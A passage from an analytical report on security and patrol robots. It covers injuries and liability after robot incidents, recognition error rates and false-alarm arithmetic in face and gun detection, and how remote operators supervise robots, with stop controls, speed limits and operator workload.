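### Chengdu, Macau and the effect of surprise

It is less clear whether the machine was at fault in Chengdu, where a 1.6-metre humanoid robot and an elderly spectator fell over together in a shopping mall on 3 February 2026. According to 星岛头条's *机械人成都商场表演酿意外 与老人相碰双双倒地* (2026), a Hong Kong report based on video and witnesses, the robot left its preset path about ten minutes into a show and moved towards the audience. There was no barrier, and the spectator tried to step back but the crowd behind was too dense. The spectator had soft-tissue bruising and left hospital the next day.

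The business that ran the show called the collision an accident and said the robot's program had no fault, although it was sending the robot away for inspection. That denial is hard to assess because a robot can leave its path even when its program works as written, for example if its feet slip or its estimate of its position is wrong. Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* also describes the collision, but it relies on a news agency citing local media. Neither account establishes why the robot changed direction or whether anyone was steering it.

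The crowd made the collision worse because it left no room to get away. A rule that keeps spectators one metre from a robot may be enough for one row of people but not for five.

A robot can also send somebody to hospital without touching them. In Macau in 2026, a woman looking at her phone suddenly noticed a humanoid robot behind her and became so upset that she needed hospital treatment. Police said there was no physical contact, according to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*. A man in his fifties was testing the robot before using it to promote his business.

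Hamad and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers measured how often a robot's movements made people flinch, and how this depended on the robot's speed and distance. People got used to the robot quickly, while their age, sex and profession had no significant effect. Office workers who meet the same patrol robot every night should therefore soon stop flinching, but airport passengers may meet it only once and have no chance to get used to it. Somebody who steps back in surprise at the top of an escalator could be badly hurt, even though the robot's record would show no collision. A security robot should approach people from the front where it can, and make enough noise for them to hear it coming.

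A robot can also hit people by falling down an escalator. In a mall in Fuzhou, a shopping guide robot fell down an escalator and knocked over passengers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 134*. It had apparently driven there by itself. If the 190-kilogram K5 fell four metres, about one floor, it would release roughly 7,500 joules, more than 40 times its energy at walking pace. Stopping reliably at stairs and escalators thus matters much more than a small improvement in the robot's bumper.

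These press reports can't provide an injury rate. Robots in shows also kick and wave their arms beside an audience, which a patrol robot has no reason to do. Still, the accidents are a reason not to assume that a machine becomes safe when a person takes control. The operator needs training, a clear view, a machine that stops on command and a speed limit that they can't override.

### Who pays for the injury?

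In March 2024, a delivery robot knocked over a child in a restaurant in Chaozhou, China, and a court had to divide the blame. The child, who was not yet four, had been running about and suffered a cut at the left eyebrow. The restaurant paid part of the medical bill and didn't charge for the meal, but the two sides couldn't agree on compensation. The family sued for more than 10,000 yuan, arguing that the restaurant had no safety signs and too little protection. The restaurant replied that its staff had repeatedly told the mother to look after her child.

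The court found that the restaurant had not sufficiently proved that it met its duty to keep customers safe. It also found that the child's guardian had been careless, and ordered the restaurant to bear half of the loss. According to 方's article, the judge who handled the case advises businesses to put up clear signs, plan the robots' routes sensibly, maintain the machines and train staff.

The ruling depended on how the restaurant ran its premises, and the family didn't have to prove that the robot was defective. The restaurant's duty to protect the public also applies where security robots work, because China's Civil Code names malls, stations and airports among the places it covers. Someone injured by a defective product has a separate claim against its manufacturer or seller. If a third party causes the injury, that party is liable first, and a business that failed in its own duty bears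 supplementary liability.

These rules become harder to apply when several companies run one robot. In the Xiangyang case, a lawyer interviewed by 胡 said the company that employed the operator would be directly liable. The museum would have supplementary liability and could recover what it paid from that company, while the manufacturer would owe nothing unless someone proved the robot was defective. A security robot in a mall might involve a manufacturer, a guard company whose remote staff can steer it, the mall's owner and a separate firm that maintains the lifts and Wi-Fi. After a collision, each of them could plausibly blame another.

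Insurance can pay the victim while the companies argue, but insurers have little past data for setting prices. An insurance employee told 胡 that her company sells cover for injuries caused by robots and mostly negotiates the terms case by case. The lawyer also pointed out that traffic police issue an official finding after a car accident, but often no trusted outsider investigates a robot accident. In Xiangyang, the museum and the girl's parents took more than nine months to settle.

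### Who has the robot's logs?

A bystander's video may show a robot hitting a child, but not whether the robot failed to detect the child, detected the child and failed to brake, or obeyed an operator's command. The robot's logs could distinguish these cases, but they normally belong to a company that may have to pay compensation. Zheng Fei, a law professor quoted by 方, says this makes it difficult for victims to prove what caused the injury and who was at fault. The Xiangyang family asked several times for the operator's qualifications and training history, and 中国新闻周刊 reported that nobody had produced them.

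China's Supreme People's Court addressed part of this problem in an opinion on AI disputes in September 2026. Article 9 confirms that manufacturers and sellers are liable for harm from defective AI products. Article 17 allows people to ask a court to collect evidence they can't obtain for reasons outside their control, and the court can also do so on its own initiative when necessary. This could help a family in a dispute like the one at the Stanford mall, where the boy's parents disagreed with the company about what its machine had recorded, but it is less useful if the robot has overwritten the data. Zheng also proposes rules on keeping accident data and, in highly technical cases, some shift in the burden of proof.

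The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive can shift the burden of proof to the company. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company can prove otherwise. A manufacturer covered by these rules therefore has a strong reason to keep its logs and hand them over.

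Good records can also protect the building's owner. The Chaozhou restaurant said its staff had warned the mother, but it couldn't produce enough evidence to persuade the court. A mall that uses a security robot could require the supplier to save data from the minutes before and after any contact, including the robot's speed, what its sensors detected, every operator command, and whether the robot was driving itself. The contract should also require these records for sudden stops and visitor complaints, because a robot that doesn't detect that it has rolled over a foot won't log a collision.

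## How often do these systems misidentify people, objects and events?

A security robot's false alert can harm someone, because a guard or police officer may act on it. The robot can also drive past an intruder and report no incident. The risk of each error depends on what the software has to recognise, and software that is very good at one kind of recognition can be poor at another.

### Four tasks with different errors

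| Task | Example of a false alarm | Example of a missed detection |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that a person is present | Reporting a coat stand as a person | Overlooking an intruder behind a shelf |
| Recognising who it is | Matching a visitor to somebody else on a watchlist | Failing to match someone who is on it |
| Recognising an object | Reporting an umbrella as a gun | Overlooking a gun under a jacket |
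| Judging behaviour | Reporting a parent who is waiting for a child | Ignoring a thief who behaves like a customer |

Unlike the first three tasks, judging behaviour often has no checkable right answer. Two experienced guards might disagree about whether a man is loitering.

Some designers replace the judgement with a rule. *SafeGuard ASF* (Canh, Viet and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid factory robot that reports an intruder if a person is in a restricted zone, nobody should be there at that hour, and the person doesn't match anyone on a list of authorised staff. The rule is easy to check, but the robot would not report an authorised employee who was stealing. The paper's success rates are unusable because they are not multiples of 5%, as they would have to be with the 20 trials it reports per scenario.

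Recognition errors also have the opposite effect when a system uses a staff list instead of a watchlist. A wrong match lets an intruder through rather than causing a false alarm, and a failure to recognise an employee causes a false alarm.

### How the alert threshold works

Recognition software usually gives each picture a score and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a supplier tests a gun detector on 1,000 pictures with a gun and 100,000 without. With invented but plausible numbers, the results might look like this:

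| Threshold | Guns detected | Guns missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 950 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 800 | 200 | 10 |

All three rows describe the same software. A supplier could truthfully advertise 99 per cent detection from the first row and a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 from the last, but no buyer could get both at once. NIST, the US standards institute that tests face recognition software, warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90 per cent chance of a match.

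A school district in Utica, New York, made its walk-through scanner more sensitive after a student carried a hunting knife through it in 2022 and stabbed a classmate. The rate of false alarms doubled, according to Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reported that the district eventually went back to metal detectors. The scanner was not a camera, but its sensitivity setting involved the same trade-off between missed detections and false alarms.

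The owner of a system chooses the threshold, and the right choice depends on how the results will be used. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) contrasts two policies for face searches. In a "lights out" search, the system accepts a match without human review, so it needs a high threshold. In an investigation, the system uses no threshold and returns the most similar faces for a person to review. This search produces candidates even when the person being searched for is not in the database.

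### Why most gun alerts would be false

Suppose a building screens 5,000 people a day and one in a million has a gun. Its software detects 99 per cent of guns and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of unarmed people.

The false alarms come to 5,000 × 0.001, or five a day. An armed person arrives once every 200 days on average, and the software detects one about every 202 days. In that time it also raises about 1,010 false alarms. The chance that any given alert is real is

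(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.00099,

or about one in 1,000. The reason is the low base rate: there are so many unarmed people that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more alerts than the guns do.

| Software | False alarms | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 5 a day | One every 202 days | 1 in 1,011 |
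| Perfect detection, 0.1% false alarms | 5 a day | One every 200 days | 1 in 1,001 |
| 99% detection, 0.01% false alarms | One every two days | One every 202 days | 1 in 102 |
| 99% detection, 0.0001% false alarms | One every 200 days | One every 202 days | About 1 in 2 |

Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold means guards respond three or four times a week instead of five times a day, but 101 of every 102 alerts are still false. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate. The base rate of one in a million is an assumption. At a site where guns are ten times as common, the share of alerts that are real would rise by as much as it would with a tenfold cut in the false alarm rate.

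The trade magazine Campus Safety considers one false alarm per 2,000 people very good for camera-based gun detection. In this building, that would be two or three false alarms a day. The magazine also mistakenly gives the rate as 0.005 per cent of alerts. One in 2,000 is 0.05 per cent, and it is a share of the people who walk past, not of the alerts. With the base rate above, more than 99 per cent of the alerts would be false.

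A buyer should also ask what the supplier counts as one check. If each of the 5,000 people is in view for ten seconds and the software examines ten images a second, it makes 500,000 checks a day. Keeping false alarms to five a day would then require an error rate of one in 100,000 images. Software can ignore a detection that appears in only one image, but that won't help if it mistakes an umbrella for a gun in every image. A patrol robot can repeat the mistake each time it passes the same person.

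Alerts are much more likely to be correct in routine tasks, such as checking doors, because the problems the robot looks for are more common. Suppose a robot checks 200 doors a night and one in 50 is open when it should be shut. If the software detects 95 per cent of open doors and wrongly reports 1 per cent of shut ones, it produces about four correct alerts and two false ones. Two-thirds of its alerts are therefore correct, even though it has a lower detection rate and a higher false-alarm rate than the gun detector.

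### Face recognition with good photographs

Of the four tasks, recognising people has the best independent evidence, because NIST regularly tests software from many companies on photographs they have not seen. In its July 2024 results, one algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 per cent of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in NIST's searches of police photographs, including one of a database of 12 million people. By its own account, it had also cut its errors with visa and border photographs by more than 40 per cent since 2025, but that percentage doesn't show how many errors remain.

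Lower-ranked products are less accurate, but still good. NIST also tests whether software can determine if two photographs show the same person. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that the algorithm ranked 112th out of more than 350 failed to match 1.08 per cent of pairs of border photographs that showed the same person, at a threshold that allowed one false match per million comparisons.

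Even a false match rate of one in a million can produce daily errors when a system checks many people against a long watchlist. If a mall compares 5,000 visitors a day with a list of 1,000 banned people, it makes five million comparisons and should expect about five false matches a day. This assumes that the software compares each visitor with each listed person separately, as only some search algorithms do.

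Grother, who works on these tests at NIST, argues that a leading algorithm will always find a person who is in the database, barring cases such as twins, if the pictures are recent enough and fall within a "capture envelope" of limits on factors such as blur, lighting, resolution and head angle. That envelope has grown. In 2026 he put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search it with other photographs of himself. They found him even from a photograph with his head turned by 90 degrees, though most or all of them failed on a few of his other pictures. One man's photographs can't provide an error rate, but they show that the best software can match pictures very different from passport-style portraits.

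### Face recognition with ordinary video

In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) compared the best face recognition algorithms from 2015 and 2024 on the same videos. Most of the people in them were walking past the camera, as people do in a concourse. The false matches per hour in this table are the number that NIST allowed divided by the length of the video.

| Setting | People in database | False matches per hour of video | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
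|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport boarding gate | 48,000 | 3.3 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1.3 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 1.0 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 1.5 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 0.2 | 35% | 5% |
| News video | 935 | 8.6 | 62% | 20% |

The systems have improved so much that results from 2015 are badly out of date, but the remaining errors still matter at scale. A station with 50 cameras like those in the concourse, running 16 hours a day, would get about 170 false matches a day at the rate in the table. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but the software would then miss more than 5 per cent of the people on the list.

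Faces in news video remain difficult to recognise because they are often turned well away from the camera and because the photographs in the database were also taken in uncontrolled conditions. A shop that builds its watchlist from old security footage would have the same problem with its database.

The results are also a best case for a robot. The lowest miss rates in different settings may belong to different algorithms, so one product might not achieve them all. An algorithm got full credit if it identified the person at any point in the video. NIST also allowed it up to 1.5 seconds of processing per image for each person, on one processor core. At 30 images a second, software that used all of that time would need 45 seconds to process one second of video of one person. To keep up with live video, a robot would need faster hardware or have to skip most of the images.

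### Differences between groups

Face recognition makes more errors for some groups than for others, and missed matches have different causes from false matches. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend heavily on picture quality. Too little light can make dark-skinned people harder to recognise, too much can do the same for fair-skinned people, and a camera at the wrong height captures very tall or short people at an angle. False matches differ between groups even with excellent photographs. One reason may be that the developer trained the algorithm on too few pictures of a group, so it rates different people from that group as too similar.

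False match rates can differ widely by country of birth. Grother gives results for one algorithm, with its threshold set to produce about one false match per 33,000 comparisons overall. Among men aged 20 to 35, it wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs of different men born in Poland, one in 1,600 pairs born in Vietnam and one in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana. If a watchlist contained 100 other men of a visitor's age group and country of birth, the chance of a false match with at least one of them would be about 0.4 per cent for a visitor born in Poland and 6 per cent for one born in Ghana. A stricter threshold would reduce both risks, and the differences vary between algorithms, so a buyer needs the figures for the exact product and threshold.

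The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The US Federal Trade Commission found that the system produced thousands of false matches, according to Hom and colleagues. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes confrontations with customers and a search of an 11-year-old girl. The commission found higher false match rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The federation also counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition, as of March 2026. The total number of searches is unknown, so these arrests can't be used to calculate an error rate.

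### What a moving camera changes

A fixed camera always looks at the same scene, so its software can learn the normal background and flag changes. An installer can also set the threshold for that view and its lighting. When a robot moves, everything in the picture changes, so its software has to recognise a person or a gun by appearance alone, against backgrounds that may not have been in the test.

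The robot's camera also has to capture enough detail. If the camera has a 90-degree view and produces an image 1,920 pixels wide, a face 16 centimetres across covers about 15 pixels at ten metres, 31 at five and 77 at two. If the robot turns at 30 degrees a second and each exposure lasts a fiftieth of a second, the face at five metres blurs by about ten pixels, a third of its width. The blur is worse at night, when many indoor patrols take place.

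As a robot approaches a person, its camera captures the face in more pixels but from a steeper angle. The camera on Ring's Rover rises to about 1.2 metres, while a man's eyes might be at 1.65 metres, so it looks up at him by about 5 degrees from five metres away and 13 degrees from two. Leading algorithms can cope with that, but a weaker one may not. A legged robot's camera is usually lower still. Low cameras also lose sight of people behind desks, luggage and other people.

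Poor images increase both false matches and missed matches. Grother shows a 32 by 24 pixel image that gets a high score against a photograph of a different person, and reports that both errors become more common as the head turns away. A threshold that produces one false match per million with good portraits may therefore produce many more on patrol. Grother recommends keeping unsuitable images out of the software. A robot could reject an image in which the face is too small or blurred and, unlike a fixed camera, move to take a better one.

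These effects don't show whether robots or fixed cameras are more accurate overall. NIST's 2024 video test pooled footage from drones with footage from cameras on poles, so the pooled results don't isolate the effect of movement. None of the robot studies in this section ran a fixed camera alongside the robot. A building owner could compare the two cheaply by having volunteers walk past both, some carrying replica guns and others umbrellas, and counting the errors made by the robot and by the camera.

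### Camera-based gun detection

On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing a 16-year-old girl and wounding another student before killing himself. The school had Omnilert's gun-detection software running on its security cameras, but the software raised no alert. Omnilert told Undark that the gun had not been visible to any camera running the software. The company has since advised schools to turn the software on for every suitable camera.

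A supplier's detection rate normally assumes that the camera can see the gun. The rate that matters to a school is lower:

share of guns detected = share visible to a camera × share of visible guns that the software recognises.

If a camera gets a clear view of 30 per cent of guns and the software recognises 99 per cent of those, the system detects about 30 per cent of all guns. Better recognition software would barely raise that figure. A metal detector at the door can find a gun in a bag, where the camera can't see it.

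A patrol robot is even less likely to be in the right place. Suppose it completes a round every 30 minutes and can see the cafeteria for 20 seconds each time. If the gun is out for 17 seconds at a random moment, the two periods overlap about 2 per cent of the time. The robot could respond to another alarm, but it would need 75 seconds to drive 100 metres at walking pace.

The published successes don't give a detection rate either. ZeroEyes, one of Omnilert's competitors, told Undark it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but that total leaves out the guns it missed. SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms and another where a similar system mistook a bag of crisps for a weapon.

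Undark reported in February 2026 that there appeared to be no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how effective commercial AI weapons detection is, in schools or elsewhere. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told the magazine that the algorithms work well scientifically but that their real-world success remains unknown. A Brazilian team went through about 10,500 papers and found only 13 about using computer vision to detect weapons in schools and other public spaces. Part of the problem is that independent testers can't always get the equipment. Evolv, which makes the walk-through scanners that Utica used, refused to let the research company IPVM buy one for testing, according to the ACLU of South Dakota. A school should sign a contract only if it gives the school the right to run and publish its own tests.

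### Vision-language models on patrol

Older detectors recognise only the types of object that their developers chose in advance. A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text, so without training a new detector, an operator can ask it whether anything is blocking the fire exit. Researchers have begun to put these models on patrol robots.

*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) tested a small wheeled robot in a university workshop and corridor. The system gave the correct answer in 114 of 125 trials (91 per cent). One model captioned each picture, and a separate language model read the caption and a summary of which parts of the picture had mattered most. The second model never received the picture, so it had little chance of noticing a gun that the caption left out.

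That figure is weak evidence of how the robot would perform on real patrols. The researchers placed large printed pictures of bags, warning signs and blockages along the route, and these filled most of the robot's view. In a mall full of advertising posters, reporting a picture of a hazard would be a false alarm. The system was also slow, taking between 2.5 and 25 seconds to respond, with 84 per cent of responses within 14 seconds. A robot at walking pace would travel 19 metres in 14 seconds. The study used older, weaker models than those available in 2026, so its error rate and delays may be out of date.

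*Harness Robotic OS* (Yan, Heng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test on a real site, in which a four-legged robot patrolled a residential estate, mostly outdoors, with eight inspection points on its route. The robot's software sent pictures to Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model released in 2025, along with the time, the location and the inspection rules for that spot. The system detected 95 per cent of overflowing bins and blocked fire passages, 90 per cent of blocked lanes, 88 per cent of standing water and 85 per cent of damaged facilities. Staff then reviewed the alerts.

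These results are encouraging for routine inspection, but they need checking. Yan and colleagues don't report how many hazards the robot encountered, so 95 per cent could mean 19 out of 20 or 950 out of 1,000. They also report an overall miss rate below 5 per cent, but their rates for individual hazards imply that the software missed at least 5 per cent of every type. These figures are inconsistent unless they measure different things. Most of the researchers work for Country Garden Services, a property-management company, so the test was not independent.

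The trial also doesn't show how well the system would detect intruders or guns. Overflowing bins are common, don't move and look much alike. The reported false alarm rate of under 5 per cent would be tolerable for bins, but if it applied to each of the 5,000 people in the earlier example, it could produce up to 250 false gun alerts a day.

### Do these systems fail outside their training conditions?

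Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told 404 Media that AI decision systems perform well in narrow circumstances but can perform "miserably" in situations their training data didn't cover. She also said AI can't handle the ambiguous situations that guards and police face every day, and she doesn't expect this to change soon.

Good evidence from older and narrower systems supports the claim about training data. Zhang and colleagues' weakened navigation policy, for example, collided on most trips once the crowd exceeded the maximum used in training. Face recognition also gets worse when pictures are taken outside the conditions it was designed for, and the operator can't tell from a high score that the picture was unsuitable.

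Newer models weaken the argument but don't refute it. The best miss rate in NIST's concourse videos fell from 35 to 5 per cent in nine years, so the software now works in conditions where it once failed. Vision-language models are trained on such varied pictures that many things a patrol robot encounters will resemble something in their training data. Yan and colleagues' robot could use one general model to look for both blocked passages and standing water. However, they tested it on one estate with a fixed list of hazards, and they say they have yet to solve the problems of unfamiliar hazards and ambiguous observations. Qwen3-VL is not the strongest model available in late 2026, so its errors don't show the limit of what such models can do.

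The ambiguity Cummings describes is harder to resolve with better recognition. A model can perfectly describe a man carrying a computer out of an office at 11 p.m. and still be unable to determine whether he works there. Some of this ambiguity comes from missing records. Yan and colleagues already supply their model with the location and the rules that apply there, and a security company could add staff lists, delivery schedules and repair bookings. These records could show that the man has permission to move the computer. If they don't mention him, he may be a thief, or his manager may have forgotten to record the permission.

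A buyer can test the first half of Cummings's argument. The supplier stages 100 events in the conditions it recommends, and the buyer stages another 100 with different lighting, crowds, clothing and camera angles. If the robot detects 95 of the first set and 75 of the second, it has a serious problem outside the recommended conditions. If it detects 95 and 90, the difference could easily be chance, and the buyer would need several hundred events in each set to be sure.

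## How do operators keep people in control?

Software often can't tell whether a man carrying a computer out of an office at night has permission to take it, so a person has to decide what to do. Security companies differ in who sees the robot's video, who may act on it and how quickly they can respond.

### Remote specialists who check alerts

*Cobalt Command Center*, published by Cobalt under its earlier name, Cobalt Robotics, describes two roles. Pilots look after the robots' movement, and event analysts check what the software has recognised. If a robot meets an unexpected obstacle, a pilot makes sure the area is safe and then guides the robot to a place where it can continue. Pilots also change the route when the customer closes a corridor or holds an event.

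An analyst compares each event with the customer's instructions and decides how to report it. A minor event may only go into the daily report, while a serious one can lead to a phone call. This choice affects the speed of the response more than the analyst's work does, because an email sent at 3 a.m. may go unread until morning even if the analyst checked the alert within seconds. The customer should specify which events require a call and whom the analyst should try next if nobody answers.

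Some events may never reach a specialist. Cobalt Robotics explained in *Robot Specialists* (2018) that its software sometimes responded automatically and contacted a person when it didn't know how to respond. If the software mistook a burglary for a routine event, nobody would review the mistake. Cobalt AI now promises that specialists verify events, but it doesn't explain on its product page whether they also check a sample of the events the software dismisses.

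Specialists can also drive the robot. In Cobalt's example of a fire alarm, the specialist confirms the alarm, steers the robot around the building, asks people to leave and checks that they have gone. But most wheeled robots can't open a closed office door, so the specialist could check only the areas visible to the robot.

New specialists spend their first week on online lessons, small-group teaching and practical exercises, then continue training while running robots at customers' sites. The operator in the Xiangyang museum accident was also still in training, so a buyer should ask whether trainees may steer a robot near the public without an experienced colleague watching.

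### An operations centre that steers the robot

Asylon's staff regularly take over steering its robots. The company's chief executive, Damon Henry, estimates that the robots can navigate about 90 per cent of a typical patrol autonomously, according to The Next Web's *Security guards quit at nearly twice the rate of other workers* (2026). Operators step in at road crossings, doorways and other complicated spots, and a person verifies every threat. Asylon's vice president Kurt George explained in ABC15's *Meet the “DroneDog”* that a person may also steer the robot to the scene of an alert from the start.

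The operators see the robot's live video, but the customer usually decides on the physical response. At Citizens Bank's Rhode Island campus, an outdoor site, the robot looks for open doors, people who seem to be hiding and vehicles left running. According to Security Management's *Prioritizing Patrols*, the robot alerts an analyst at Asylon, who calls the bank's operations centre. Staff there can send a guard to a propped door or call the police about something more serious.

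ASIS International's *Lessons Learned from Letting the DroneDogs Out* describes how a woman cut through the fence of a Californian utility yard with bolt cutters in December 2023. She threw rocks at the security robot, tried to push it over and chased it around before trying to steal copper cable. An operator watching the video alerted the guards on site, and she fled without the cable. The operator's most useful action was to contact people who could reach the yard, though the account comes from Asylon's co-founder and doesn't give the guards' response time.

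Software is starting to take over some of that communication. In March 2026, Asylon announced a link to Thrive Logic, whose AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) can monitor patrol video, trigger alerts and notify the customer. A person can still verify every threat if the system holds each notification until an analyst has checked it. If the system sends it immediately, the customer's guard may be the first person to check it and needs to know that.

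### Guards in the building

A security robot began a public trial at a bus terminal in Kuala Lumpur in June 2026, looking for unattended bags, smokers, blocked paths and people lying on the ground. The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL’s bus terminal* reported that a controller in the terminal's control room receives and assesses each alert, and can send the nearest guard and speak to passengers through the robot. The newspaper's information comes from the company that manages security at the terminal, and the article includes no results.

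Combining these jobs saves a phone call, but the walk may still take longer than everything else. Suppose an outside analyst takes 75 seconds to open and judge an alert, a call to the site takes 60 seconds, and the staff there need 30 seconds to choose a response. A guard 200 metres away then walks for about two and a half minutes. The total is a little over five minutes, and removing the call would cut it to just over four. Starting with a guard 50 metres away would save almost two minutes. These times are invented, but a building manager could measure the real ones in an afternoon.

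Knightscope justifies selling guards with its robots by arguing in *The Autonomous Security Force* that a machine can't make the judgement that matters or have the authority to act. Offering guards also helps it compete for large contracts, because many customers require bidders to be licensed guarding companies, according to Rocking Robots' *Knightscope is building an army*.

### One pilot for the whole flight

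A security drone often has a pilot who is responsible from take-off to landing, even when software follows the route. At Citizens Bank, a pilot at Asylon's operations centre launches the drone when the robot dog goes back to recharge, and watches the video during the flight. At another site, beside a railway line, a pilot noticed two warm shapes moving next to a train, flew closer and concluded that two people were robbing it. The company called the site's security staff and the police.

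Assigning one pilot to each drone provides the closest supervision, since the pilot can react without first working out which machine needs help. But the pilot has to fly and interpret the video at the same time. In a narrow corridor, flying may take so much attention that the pilot misses somebody in a doorway. A second person can watch the video instead, and the American school projects in which remote pilots may use force rely on a team.

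Asylon's *Robotic Security Operations Center* advertises pilots licensed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The license is worth having outdoors, but the agency's rules don't apply indoors, so the owner has to require trained pilots in the contract. Their training should include practice in corridors, with people present and with a failing connection.

### Limits set before the patrol

Operating limits protect people even when nobody is watching the robot. They specify where and when it may operate, how fast it may move, and how crowded the building may be while it is running. The Times Square robot, for instance, patrolled only from midnight to 6 a.m. and stayed off the platforms.

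A speed cap should depend on how far ahead the robot can see. It has to stop before it meets a person who is walking towards it, so the clear distance d must be at least

d = v × t + v² ÷ 2a + u × (t + v ÷ a),

where v is the robot's speed, u the person's, t the reaction time and a the braking. The first two terms are the robot's stopping distance, and the last is how far the person walks in the meantime. With half a second to react and braking at one metre per second squared, a robot that can see two metres past a corner could drive at 1.56 metres per second if the person stood still. If the person is walking at 1.34 metres per second, the cap falls to 0.62. That is less than half of the three miles an hour that Axios reported for office robots, so a single cap for the whole building will be too high at blind corners or needlessly low in open halls. Someone running would need more room still.

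Operators have to fit the limits on when and where a robot can go to the building's timetable, so that it stays away from an airport gate while a plane unloads, for example. The robot's map should also include waiting points where it can park without blocking an emergency exit, a bed lift or the approach to an escalator.

Crowd limits are the hardest to enforce because a person or sensor has to notice when the crowd is too dense. A usable rule might be that the robot goes to a waiting point once it has counted more than a set number of people nearby for 30 seconds. It should leave while it still has a way out. Fixed cameras can help, since the robot can't see people behind the first row.

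A limit also fails if the wrong person can change it. Cobalt's customers can send a robot to a location from their own dashboard, and Cobalt's pilots can route it around a special event. If a manager sends the robot into that event by mistake, the system should refuse or ask for confirmation from someone authorized to lift the restriction. It should record who lifts the restriction and restore it automatically at the end of the shift.

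### Stop buttons and lost connections

People near the robot need a stop button they can see and reach, and the remote operator needs a stop command that works in every mode. The button is more dependable because it doesn't need a radio link, but it helps only someone close enough to press it. A frightened visitor may not know what it does, so a large red button labelled "stop" is better than a symbol on a touchscreen.

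Staff may also need to act after a robot stops. If it stops with a wheel on someone's foot, staff should be able to release its brakes and push it off, and they need to practise this.

Engineers use a timer called a watchdog to detect a lost remote connection. The operator's controls send a signal several times a second, and if the signals stop for too long, the robot carries out a default action, such as braking. If the timer allows one second without a signal, a robot moving at 1.34 metres per second travels 1.34 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.9 metres while braking, a total of 2.24 metres. At 0.5 metres per second, the total is about 0.6 metres. A low speed cap during teleoperation therefore makes a lost connection much less dangerous.

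The right default depends on what the robot was doing. A robot that an operator was steering should stop, because the operator may have been avoiding something the robot's sensors missed. A robot patrolling an empty floor by itself can reasonably continue to the nearest waiting point, provided its obstacle sensors still work. Drones have no equally safe default.

Systems also need a default for unanswered alerts. If a robot reports an open door and no operator responds within a minute, the system could pass the alert to a second operator and then to the guard on site. Guards will make some unnecessary trips, but without this default an alert could go unanswered until the end of the shift. If an alert could lead to the use of force, the system should never treat a lack of response as approval.

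### How many robots can one person supervise?

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise without neglecting any of them. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who study how people work with robots, proposed the measure in 2003. Suppose a robot can be left alone for N minutes and then needs I minutes of attention. It takes up a share I ÷ (N + I) of the operator's time, so the number of robots that would fill all of it is

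fan-out = (N + I) ÷ I = N ÷ I + 1.

If each robot needs a takeover every nine minutes, close to the indoor rate in the Munich field test, and each takeover lasts one minute, fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. The added 1 is the robot the operator is helping while the other nine drive by themselves.

The maximum of ten assumes that no two robots need help at the same time. In practice, two sometimes will, and one will have to wait. The table shows what happens if requests arrive at random and handling times vary randomly around an average of one minute.

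| Robots per operator | Share of time operator is busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 20% | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 48% | 39% | 31 seconds |
| 8 | 71% | 64% | 1 minute 15 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 78% | 2 minutes 1 second |

With ten robots, an average of 2.5 are stuck at any moment, either waiting for help or getting it. The wait matters a great deal if a robot is blocking a hospital bed, but it may not matter if the robot is parked in an empty corridor.

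Requests also tend to arrive at the same time. A Wi-Fi failure can stop every robot in a building, and an evacuation fills all the corridors at once. If ten robots need help at the same moment and one operator spends a minute on each, the last robot waits nine minutes. The table assumes that requests arrive at random, so its figures are too optimistic for the moments when supervision matters most.

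The calculation also leaves out the alerts. If each robot sends four an hour and the operator spends 90 seconds on each, they add six minutes an hour to the six that takeovers require. Each robot then needs a fifth of the operator's time, so the maximum falls from ten robots to five. If the employer wants operators to have half their time free for emergencies, the maximum is two. Assigning takeovers and alerts to different people, as Cobalt does with its pilots and analysts, stops a long alarm review from delaying help for a stuck robot, but it doesn't reduce the total work.

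Operators also need time to understand an unfamiliar scene before they use the controls. If this adds 30 seconds to each takeover, the original limit of ten falls to seven. If operators hurried, the calculated limit would return to ten, but they would also be more likely to accept whatever the software suggests, a tendency called automation bias.

### The ratios companies report

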